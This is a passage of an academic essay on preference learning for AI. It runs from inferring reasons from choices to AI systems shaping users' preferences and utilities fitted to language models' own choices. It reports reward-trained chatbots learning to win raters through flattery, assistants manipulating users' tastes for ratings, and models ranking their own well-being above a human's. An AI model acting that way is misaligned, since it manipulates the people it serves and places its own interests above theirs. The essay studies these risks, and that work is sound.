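On the value-based view, the record of Anna's choices is evidence of what she *takes* to be reasons. The system could misread what she sees in a restaurant. It could also read her correctly when she is mistaken because she hasn't heard that the chef has left. Observing more of her choices can correct only the first error. The system has to find out about the restaurant to correct the second.

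On the hybrid view, the record combines the two sources without showing how much each contributed. In the restaurant example, the food and the short walk had a total weight of 7, and just feeling like going added 1. A system that has learned only the total of 8 can't tell how much weight should remain when the food gets worse.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons, which might include desires, judgments of value and acts of will. They conclude that a system that doesn't know those reasons is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways that person would endorse. A desire-based theorist can agree, since Anna's preference for a restaurant may come from a more basic desire to eat well.

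### One choice, two possible reasons

Suppose Anna is choosing between two heaters. Heater X scores 2 for both savings and cleanliness, and heater Y scores 1 for both. One learner assumes she cares only about savings, and another assumes she cares only about cleanliness. Both score X one point higher than Y, so under the pairwise rule both predict she will choose X with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

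Suppose she is then offered a clean heater that is expensive to run (savings 1, cleanliness 2) and a dirty one that is cheap to run (savings 2, cleanliness 1). The savings learner scores the clean heater 1 point lower than the dirty one, and the cleanliness learner scores it 1 point higher. A learner that gives each feature half the weight scores the two heaters equally.

| What the learner weighs | Probability of X over Y | Probability of clean and expensive over cheap and dirty |
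|---|---|---|
| Only savings | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only cleanliness | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both, at half weight | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Comparing the other two heaters would show which learner is right. More comparisons of X with Y would not, because all three learners fit those equally well. But to choose a useful comparison, a developer has to know which features to separate, which is harder with a chatbot because two answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else at once.

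Suppose such comparisons show that Anna cares only about cleanliness. If she wants clean air for its own sake, a desire-based theorist can say the system has found the source of her reason, while a value-based theorist will say it has found what she takes to be a reason. If she cares so much about cleanliness only because a leaflet exaggerated the danger of fumes, the preference the system has learned reflects that exaggeration.

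### Whims recorded as value

Another shopper doesn't care about savings or cleanliness and chooses X only because he feels like it. His choice enters the data as X over Y, as Anna's does, and raises X's score by the same amount.

The effect is clearest when the other reasons are balanced. Suppose heaters P and Q are equally good in every way that matters, and 73 of 100 shoppers choose P because they feel like it. The learner records this whim as a difference in value of ln(73/27), or about 1, the same as the fitted gap between X and Y.

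If Q's maker then improves Q's savings by half a point, a learner that adds one point of score per point of savings will still score P 0.5 higher and predict that 62% of shoppers choose it. That prediction may be right, since people often follow their whims. But if an attraction can only break ties, all these shoppers now have more reason to choose Q. If attractions can outweigh other reasons, as Chang thinks, some shoppers may still have more reason to choose P, but we can't tell which ones from the gap.

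A gap of zero is ambiguous too. It could mean that people are indifferent, that the options are on a par, that nobody can compare them, or that half the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

When options are on a par, there may be no scores that fit people's choices. Suppose people choosing between the lemon sorbet and the apple pie pick each half the time, and still do when the pie comes with cream. But 90% choose the pie with cream over the plain pie. The even splits imply that all three desserts have the same score, while the 90% result implies that the pie with cream scores 2.2 higher than the plain pie.

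Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases the target of training is the set of scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices on average, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. If people compare each pair of desserts equally often, the best scores are about 0.58 for the pie with cream, 0 for the sorbet and −0.58 for the plain pie. The learner then predicts that 64% of people will choose the sorbet over the plain pie and 64% the pie with cream over the sorbet, although people actually split evenly on both pairs.

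Pukdee and colleagues also state the condition under which exact scores exist. Each answer must have a positive number such that the odds of choosing one answer over another equal the ratio of their numbers. The choices between desserts don't meet this condition. The condition depends on whether choices are consistent with one another, not on why people made them, so the shoppers meet it even though they chose P on a whim.

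Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that can leave some pairs unranked, and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. One representation gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. The sorbet's range could then overlap with the ranges for both pies, so that neither pie ranks above or below it. Another keeps a separate score for each value. These methods would avoid inventing a ranking between the desserts, but a range still doesn't show why someone finds them hard to rank.

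### Preferences that follow from reasons

Economists usually take preferences as given. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) derive them from the considerations that move a person and from a way of weighing combinations of them. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) call these considerations "motivationally salient" properties of the options.

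In one of their examples, two considerations about health care might motivate someone: that it is available to everyone, and that it is cheap for her. Suppose she ranks both together first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone, then neither. If both considerations motivate her, she prefers an expensive plan that covers everyone to a cheap one that doesn't. If only the cost motivates her, her preference reverses, even though she still weighs the considerations the same way.

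The model rests on two axioms.

1. If the same motivating considerations are true of two options, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If a new consideration starts to move her but is true of neither option, her preference between those two options doesn't change.

Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences, whatever motivates her at the time, satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing of combinations of reasons generates them all.

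A policy maker who considers only the prospect of cheap oil may prefer invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy. Once she also grasps what a war involves, she may prefer the investment. A system trained only on her earlier choices would predict that she still prefers the invasion, and might treat her later choice as noise or as a change of values. In the model, she weighs considerations the same way as before, but now takes one more into account.

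The whim is harder to model. By the first axiom, a shopper who sees no relevant difference between P and Q is indifferent, so the model can't represent an attraction to P that isn't an attraction to anything about it. One could add "I feel like this one" to the list of considerations, since Dietrich and List's examples of possible reasons include "I am hungry". The model would then fit the shopper's choice, but the feeling would be just one more thing that moves him, and it would remain open whether it counts in favour of choosing P.

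The range of options also limits what choices can reveal. In another of their examples, every car on the market has exactly two of three features: speed, size and environmental friendliness. A buyer can then rank speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed, yet still have orderly preferences among the actual cars, whichever features motivate her. Dietrich and List show that such a circle is impossible if, for every combination of reasons that could be true together, some option has exactly that combination. Heaters X and Y leave a similar gap in the options, because the one that saves more is also cleaner.

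A complete account of what moves someone may still leave out what *ought* to move her. A reckless driver may not care that his driving is dangerous, but the danger is still a reason for him to stop. Dietrich and List say their model can also apply to normative reasons, in which case it yields the preferences a person ought to have, but the driver's behaviour would be poor evidence of those preferences. They also leave open whether the weighing consists of judgments about what is better or of dispositions to prefer some combinations to others, so both value-based and desire-based theorists can use the model.

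### Preferences or mistakes?

The learners described so far assume that people choose roughly what they prefer. If people also reason badly, a system has to work out which choices reflect their preferences and which are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to do this, even with a rule that favours simple explanations.

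Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the system already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't rule out any more pairs.

Recall that Anna walks past one ice cream shop to reach another that is further away. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

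- She wants the ice cream at the further shop and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- At each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planner reliably gets her the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann challenge the natural reply that the first explanation is simpler than the others. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue as follows.

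1. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. The explanation on which Anna wants nothing requires only a description of her behaviour and a few extra instructions.
3. So that explanation is among the simplest.
4. To get from the sensible explanation to the one on which she wants the opposite, one only has to reverse the reward and the planner. Those two explanations are therefore about equally simple.

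The result assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a function are short. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones. It has to specify every bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong explanation.

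Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises. Yet people can judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that a machine would need some of these too.

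Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone in a hurry might forget the nearer shop or go to the further one from habit. It would be much harder to explain in this way why she would carefully work out what she wants and then always do the opposite. A system that assumed this could also give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the approach may avoid the problem, and point out that it tries to make sense of people as rational.

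The proposal narrows the options, but it doesn't refute the proof, which allows for added assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea that biases might be good uses of limited thought in the environments where humans evolved. They object that this idea would be extremely hard to apply, and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. A version based only on people's present limits avoids the second objection, but a developer still has to decide how much of someone's behaviour to attribute to those limits.

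An assumption of this kind lets a system infer preferences from behaviour. A value-based theorist needs a further step from preferences to reasons, and accounting for people's limited reasoning will not always provide it. Parfit's imagined person who wants to be in agony has deliberated perfectly well, but a value-based theorist would say that this desire gives the person no reason to seek agony.

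### What comparison data contain

These problems also arise in the data that developers use. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven sets of comparisons, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to describe each pair of answers using a few of 32 recurring differences, such as whether an answer uses emojis. A language model put the differences into words. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. With an average of four differences per pair, their method recovered about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

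In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including in answers to people who had asked about it. This is the problem of the two heaters in real data, since raters who dislike irrelevant advice and raters who dislike environmentalism would choose the same answers until the environment is relevant to a question.

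The answers raters choose between also determine which preferences the data can show. Raters for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content. If both answers in every pair take the same stance on religion, the raters' choices can't reveal which stance they prefer.

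Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, but they count against it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. A developer who mixes these datasets may end up with an average preference that suits none of them.

On LMArena, refusing had the largest effect on an answer's chance of winning, lowering it by 31 points. Users overwhelmingly chose unsafe answers over refusals that Movva and colleagues judged correct. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these choices before training a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other abilities didn't suffer. They had no evidence that the users had misreported what they wanted, so to reverse the votes they had to rely on a standard that didn't come from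 the votes, such as the harm an answer could do to someone else.

### Asking people why

If choices don't reveal people's reasons, developers could ask for them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method in which people choose between options and also report which features mattered. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, the system can infer that its weight may not matter to them. Asking which features mattered would also distinguish the savings learner from the cleanliness learner, if people know what moved them and can say so.

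There is some evidence that the differences a system finds between answers partly match the reasons people give for preferring one. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 written explanations of choices with the differences their method had found in each pair of answers. The explanation matched at least one of four differences found in the pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four chosen at random from those not found in it. Explanations can fail to match because they are brief, because the method missed something, or because the rater was wrong about her own reasons.

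Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested what people say about themselves more directly, using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as the text measures the researchers had designed to match those qualities. People who said they valued a quality did favour models that *other* people perceived as having it, but not answers that scored higher on the text measure for it.

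This fits the distinction between what someone takes to be a reason and what makes it seem like one. A rater may choose an answer because it seems informative, and it may seem informative partly because it is long. Her stated reason would be sincere and, on the value-based view, the right kind of reason, but a reward model trained on her ratings could learn to reward length.

Specific requests were more revealing than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. But personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11. Half of the participants had held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate individual tastes well.

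*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared choices with written instructions. In the experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices themselves. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, while an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. An agent needed to see only two earlier choices to predict as well as one that saw the instructions. Instructions written by an AI system in the same setting did about as well as the full set of choices, which suggests that the information can be put into words but that people find this hard to do. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which agent would serve them better.

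Those two figures come from agents that saw only choices or only instructions, so they don't show whether an agent would do better with both. When the choices and instructions led to different predictions, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions. People also didn't have to say why they preferred some risks to others. An instruction such as "avoid lotteries that might pay nothing" states a preference as much as a reason for it.

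Predicting more choices of the same kind is also a weak test of whether a system has learned someone's reasons. The savings learner and the cleanliness learner would do equally well on any number of heaters like X and Y. A written reason would improve their accuracy only when one heater saved more money and the other was cleaner. A better experiment would collect reasons along with comparisons, then test the system on choices where the features people mentioned favor different options.

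*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) notes the worry that asking people to voice their thoughts may also alter how they solve a task. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) instead records how raters read the answers they compare. One rater's attention settled on an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, in the answer they went on to choose. The reading record shows that the remark stood out, but not whether it counted for or against the answer.

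Plausible explanations of a reward model's own preferences are also often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations by changing the features they mention and checking whether the score moves as expected. For one reward model, explanations from the language model GPT-4o passed a combined test of adding and removing features 35.57% of the time, compared with 48.44% for explanations from a model trained for the task.

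Even when people state their reasons clearly, they may mean different things by the same words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what 1,500 people in the PRISM survey wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some of the people who asked for truthfulness wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. An answer that cites the scientific consensus would satisfy the first group and might annoy the last.

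People also disagreed openly. Among those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to and 76 didn't. If they all voted that way when comparing two answers, the human-like answer would win 63% of the time, and a single reward model would score it about 0.5 higher, a mild preference that nobody in either group holds.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such differences. They didn't train one to test this, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately about which values they expressed. The answers were also short, so someone who didn't mention honesty may still care about it. But many answers contained conditions that a choice between two responses can't record. For example, one person wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". That person might choose the plainer response in one conversation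 and the warmer one in the next for the same reason.

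## What if the system changes the preferences it learns from?

A system can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. Suppose a company trains Anna's assistant to earn high satisfaction ratings from her. Frozen yoghurt is easier to deliver than ice cream, and the assistant gets better ratings when it praises yoghurt. After a few months Anna prefers yoghurt, and the assistant brings it to her every evening. The assistant now satisfies her preference, but if desires supply reasons, it also gave her the reason to eat yoghurt.

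A value-based theorist will ask whether yoghurt is more worth eating than before. If Anna wants it only because the assistant exaggerated its health benefits, her new desire is baseless. But if she has come to enjoy yoghurt, her enjoyment is a reason to eat it, however she acquired the taste. So a value-based theorist can easily dismiss an induced desire for something worthless, but not an induced taste.

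A desire-based theorist can say that Anna had reason to resist the change while she still preferred ice cream. Once she has changed, though, Schroeder's formula counts her new desire like any other. To discount it, the theorist has to appeal to something else:

- **Earlier desires.** Anna used to prefer ice cream. But people outgrow old desires, as Brandt's son may outgrow his wish to ride a roller coaster at fifty.
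- **Later desires.** Sobel's transfer principle takes account of what Anna will want. But the assistant has made sure that she will want yoghurt.
- **Desires about desires.** Anna may not want a company to shape her tastes. But the assistant could weaken that wish too.
- **How the desire arose.** Perhaps deception disqualifies a desire. The theorist then has to explain why some causes disqualify a desire and others don't, since nobody chooses all the influences on what they want.

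### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers and economists faced a similar problem long before AI. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only wants matter, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

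Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, notes that Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from desires that someone induces by deliberate manipulation. Anna's taste for yoghurt is closer to a manipulated desire. But a recommender could also produce adaptive preferences if people stopped wanting the kinds of film it never offered.

Nussbaum discusses more serious cases, including one from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 45.6% of widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A policy based on these answers would have directed help to the men.

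Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too many preferences. A child who gives up hope of becoming a great opera singer is also adjusting to what is possible, and is often better off for it. Nussbaum says we need an account of what people are entitled to, such as adequate food and health care, to explain why the widows' case is different.

Changing people's preferences can also help them. Nussbaum met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had not protested about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. They then demanded clean water, and were glad of the changes. She thinks their view of the changes matters too, so she doesn't dismiss desire altogether.

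The best desire-based reply is that many of these people never lost their original preferences. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another when adequately informed, which need not involve any yearning. The fox would jump for the grapes if he could reach them, so he preferred them all along. Baber says the same about Jayamma, a woman in Nussbaum's book who carried bricks for lower pay than men and didn't complain. Baber ranks her preferences as follows:

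1. a better job, without frustration
2. her present job, without frustration
3. her present job, with frustration

She can't get a better job, so she avoids frustration by not dwelling on it. But she would still take one if she could, so improving her options would satisfy a preference she already has. This explains why her situation is bad without relying on a list of things that everyone should have.

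The reply also explains why an assistant that only soothes people may not be giving them what they want. But the reply works only if the old preference survives. Baber accepts that some preferences really adapt, though less often than critics think. If Anna would now choose yoghurt even with full information, she has no hidden preference for ice cream.

### Reward functions that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced a formal model of this problem that later work has taken up. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which include a person's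 beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule is

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. One action can therefore change both the world and how the person evaluates it. The designer has to choose which of the person's reward functions the system should maximise.

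In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A two-step version shows why the choice is hard. Suppose a system picks a video for Bob on each of two evenings. Without the system, he would watch football both times and would not change. Watching one video of a new kind changes him permanently. He rates the videos as follows.

| | Football | New kind of video |
|---|---|---|
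| Bob before the change | 1 | −1 |
| Bob after the change | 0 | 4 |

Bob now rates two evenings of football at 2 in total. If the system shows him the new kind of video twice, he rates the first −1 and the second 4, for a total of 3. Looking back, he would rate each at 4, for a total of 8. By the standards he has now, they would total −2. Mixing the two kinds never gives the best total.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In this example, they lead to the following choices.

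| Objective | How the system evaluates the videos | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By Bob's preferences at the start | Football |
| Real-time reward | By his preferences on each evening | New kind |
| Final reward | By his preferences at the end | New kind |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences he would have had without the system | Football |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his preferences on each evening, without altering how they develop | Football |
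| Myopic reward | By his preferences that evening, ignoring later evenings | Football |
| Privileged reward | By whichever preferences the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By requiring a result no worse than having no system, according to all his possible preferences | Football |

If the new videos promote conspiracy theories, football seems the right choice. But suppose they are astronomy lectures, which bore Bob at first and then become one of his great pleasures. The numbers are the same, so each objective gives the same result as before. The objectives that choose football deprive him of a welcome change, while those that choose the new videos would also have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The designer can get both cases right with the privileged objective, but only by deciding separately whether to trust Bob's preferences from before or after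 the change. Carroll and colleagues treat Yudkowsky's proposal to follow idealised desires as a version of this objective.

They argue that existing methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on comparisons is similar to maximising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. The chatbot may then learn to win raters over with flattery or an authoritative tone.

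Using initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life. A system that maximised the satisfaction of his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. Making the system ignore the future isn't a complete solution either, because it could still recommend clickbait, which can win attention now but make people distrust recommendations later.

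These objectives match several of the desire-based theorist's options, such as relying on earlier or later desires. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about which preferences to have. A reward function in the model could represent Anna's dislike of yoghurt, but not her objection to acquiring a taste for it.

### When an assistant holds people back

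An assistant could also stop people's values from changing when they should. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this risk, known as value lock-in, by simulating 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a record of its user's values and pulls her back towards those recorded values, while the values that would best suit her circumstances keep changing.

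In a simplified version with one user, these best values move at a steady speed *v*. The user adapts to them at rate *w*, the assistant pulls her towards its record with strength α, and it updates that record at rate λ. Her values eventually trail behind the best ones by a distance of

v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the paper's default settings of *w* = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, she trails by 40*v*, compared with 20*v* if the assistant has no influence on her. Raising α to 0.5 increases the gap to 120*v*. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the gap falls to 24*v*. She may not notice a problem, because in the model her trust depends on whether the assistant's values match hers, not on whether either set suits her circumstances.

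The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it can't show that they do. It also assumes that some values suit the circumstances best. Someone who rightly resisted a cruel social trend would count as lagging behind, although the paper acknowledges that resistance is sometimes morally necessary.

### Evidence that systems change people's views

The best evidence comes from a field experiment on the social media platform X. Gauthier (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reports that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*, the experiment included 4,965 active US users, and those who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage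 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because people had followed conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed and kept following them afterwards. If so, a system that later learned from the accounts they followed would partly be learning from the algorithm's earlier effects. The experiment doesn't show that maximising engagement caused the political shift, or that the new opinions were less well founded than the old ones.

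Conversation can change beliefs too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, when given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. It also cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that change, but an equally persuasive system might also be able to spread conspiracy theories.

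It is harder to tell whether a writing assistant changes people's opinions or helps to express them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote an opinion paragraph, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%). In 52.1% of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI version may have expressed what they already thought, or reading and editing it may have changed what they thought. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which biased writing assistants changed people's later attitudes as well as what they wrote.

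Researchers can also influence preferences by how they ask about them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether rewording a question would make people's answers fit the model a learner uses to interpret them. In one experiment, the researchers changed "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved in the intended direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even a clear effect might have meant only that people understood the question differently.

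### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences, since they can't prevent that influence altogether. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, which includes both objective aspects of a good life and the satisfaction of preferences. It must do so within five constraints:

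- **Inner coherence.** It should limit conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not regret the result when looking back.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
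- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish the two versions of Bob's story, because conspiracy videos give him false beliefs and astronomy lectures don't. Carroll and colleagues' objectives couldn't distinguish them from the ratings alone. The other constraints help less, because Bob may be glad of either change afterwards, so reflective endorsement could allow both, and bounded influence could slow both down equally. But epistemic integrity gives no reason to object if Anna comes to prefer yoghurt without acquiring any false beliefs.

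Bounded influence also depends on the baseline used to measure it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system, but this assumes that the tutor's influence is acceptable. They admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. For the women in Andhra Pradesh, a strict limit measured from that baseline would have preserved their low expectations.

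Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers need a further standard for which changes count as improvements. On the value-based view, a change is an improvement if it leads people to want what is more worth wanting. A desire-based theorist could instead ask people, before they start using a system, what kinds of influence they would accept. Anna might agree to let her assistant introduce her to new foods but not to let it promote whatever is cheapest to deliver. She would give this answer before the assistant had influenced her, though advertisers and other systems might already have done so.

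## Do an AI model's own preferences show what it values?

Researchers also use choices and fitted utilities to study what AI models themselves prefer. Suppose Anna's assistant picks saving a child over receiving a kayak every time she asks. Its choices, like Anna's, don't show whether the preference supplies reasons, reflects them or does neither. They also don't show whether the assistant wants anything at all, so they aren't enough to conclude that it values the child's life more.

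### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In 2025 Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, put choices of this kind to 23 language models. Each question described two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers used 500 outcomes and asked each question 20 times, ten in each order. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the values that best fitted the answers under this rule:

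P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the rule predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84% of the time. It works much like the pairwise rule for reward models, except that some utilities can be noisier than others.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by checking how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o the accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 50.3% for random answers. Accuracy tended to rise with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). More capable models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

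Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the researchers' estimate, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. To compare lives across countries, the researchers fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in each country with the curve U(N) = a ln N + b. If two countries both have an *a* of 1 and the first has a *b* that is 2.3 higher, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

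The good fit partly results from how models choose answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token, or unit of text, it already follows the pairwise rule that researchers fit to human choices, with its score for each answer as the utility. The scores for any one question can therefore be called utilities, whatever the model is like. But an outcome could get a different score when paired with a different alternative, so the accuracy on unseen pairs is a real finding about the model.

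Training might explain that finding. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* notes that alignment training adjusts a model to maximise a reward. We might therefore expect the model to look like a utility maximiser, whether or not it has values of its own. But the reward is for answers, not for events such as a fall in poverty, so this can't be the whole explanation. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the text that models first learn from also matters, because more capable models have more similar utilities. Most human writing treats a death as worse than a lost mug, and a model that predicts such writing well could reproduce that ranking.

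### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues did not give the models a "no preference" option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

Perhaps GPT-4o has no preference and the forced choice created one. Or perhaps it has learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer, just as a prejudiced person might tick "no preference" on a form. It might also have a slight inclination that can only break ties. That would explain a ranking of countries when the numbers of lives are equal, but not a willingness to give up ten lives for one. The ten-to-one figure comes from fitted curves, so offering GPT-4o that exact trade with a neutral option would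 be a useful test.

Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 opinion questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation across the 15 countries where people had answered the same questions.

Mazeika and colleagues expected some order effects. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever came first, but it chose consistently when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. They interpret always picking the first option as indifference and average over both orders, which improves the fit. But averaging may hide what Chang calls parity. Suppose GPT-4o also picked whichever came first between $3,500 and the car, although it preferred $3,500 to $3,000. By the small-improvement argument, it would not value the car and the $3,000 equally, yet averaging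 would still count them as tied.

The utilities in *Utility Engineering* stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions or added typing errors. Changing the task has a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

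The exchange rates between outcomes, meaning the ratios of their utilities, also changed. For the median pair, the ratio was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. These ratios depend on where zero utility is set, which the utility theorem doesn't determine. Trhlik and colleagues set it at "no change", so the ratios become unstable for outcomes the model barely distinguishes from no change. The changes in rank avoid this problem because they don't depend on where zero is.

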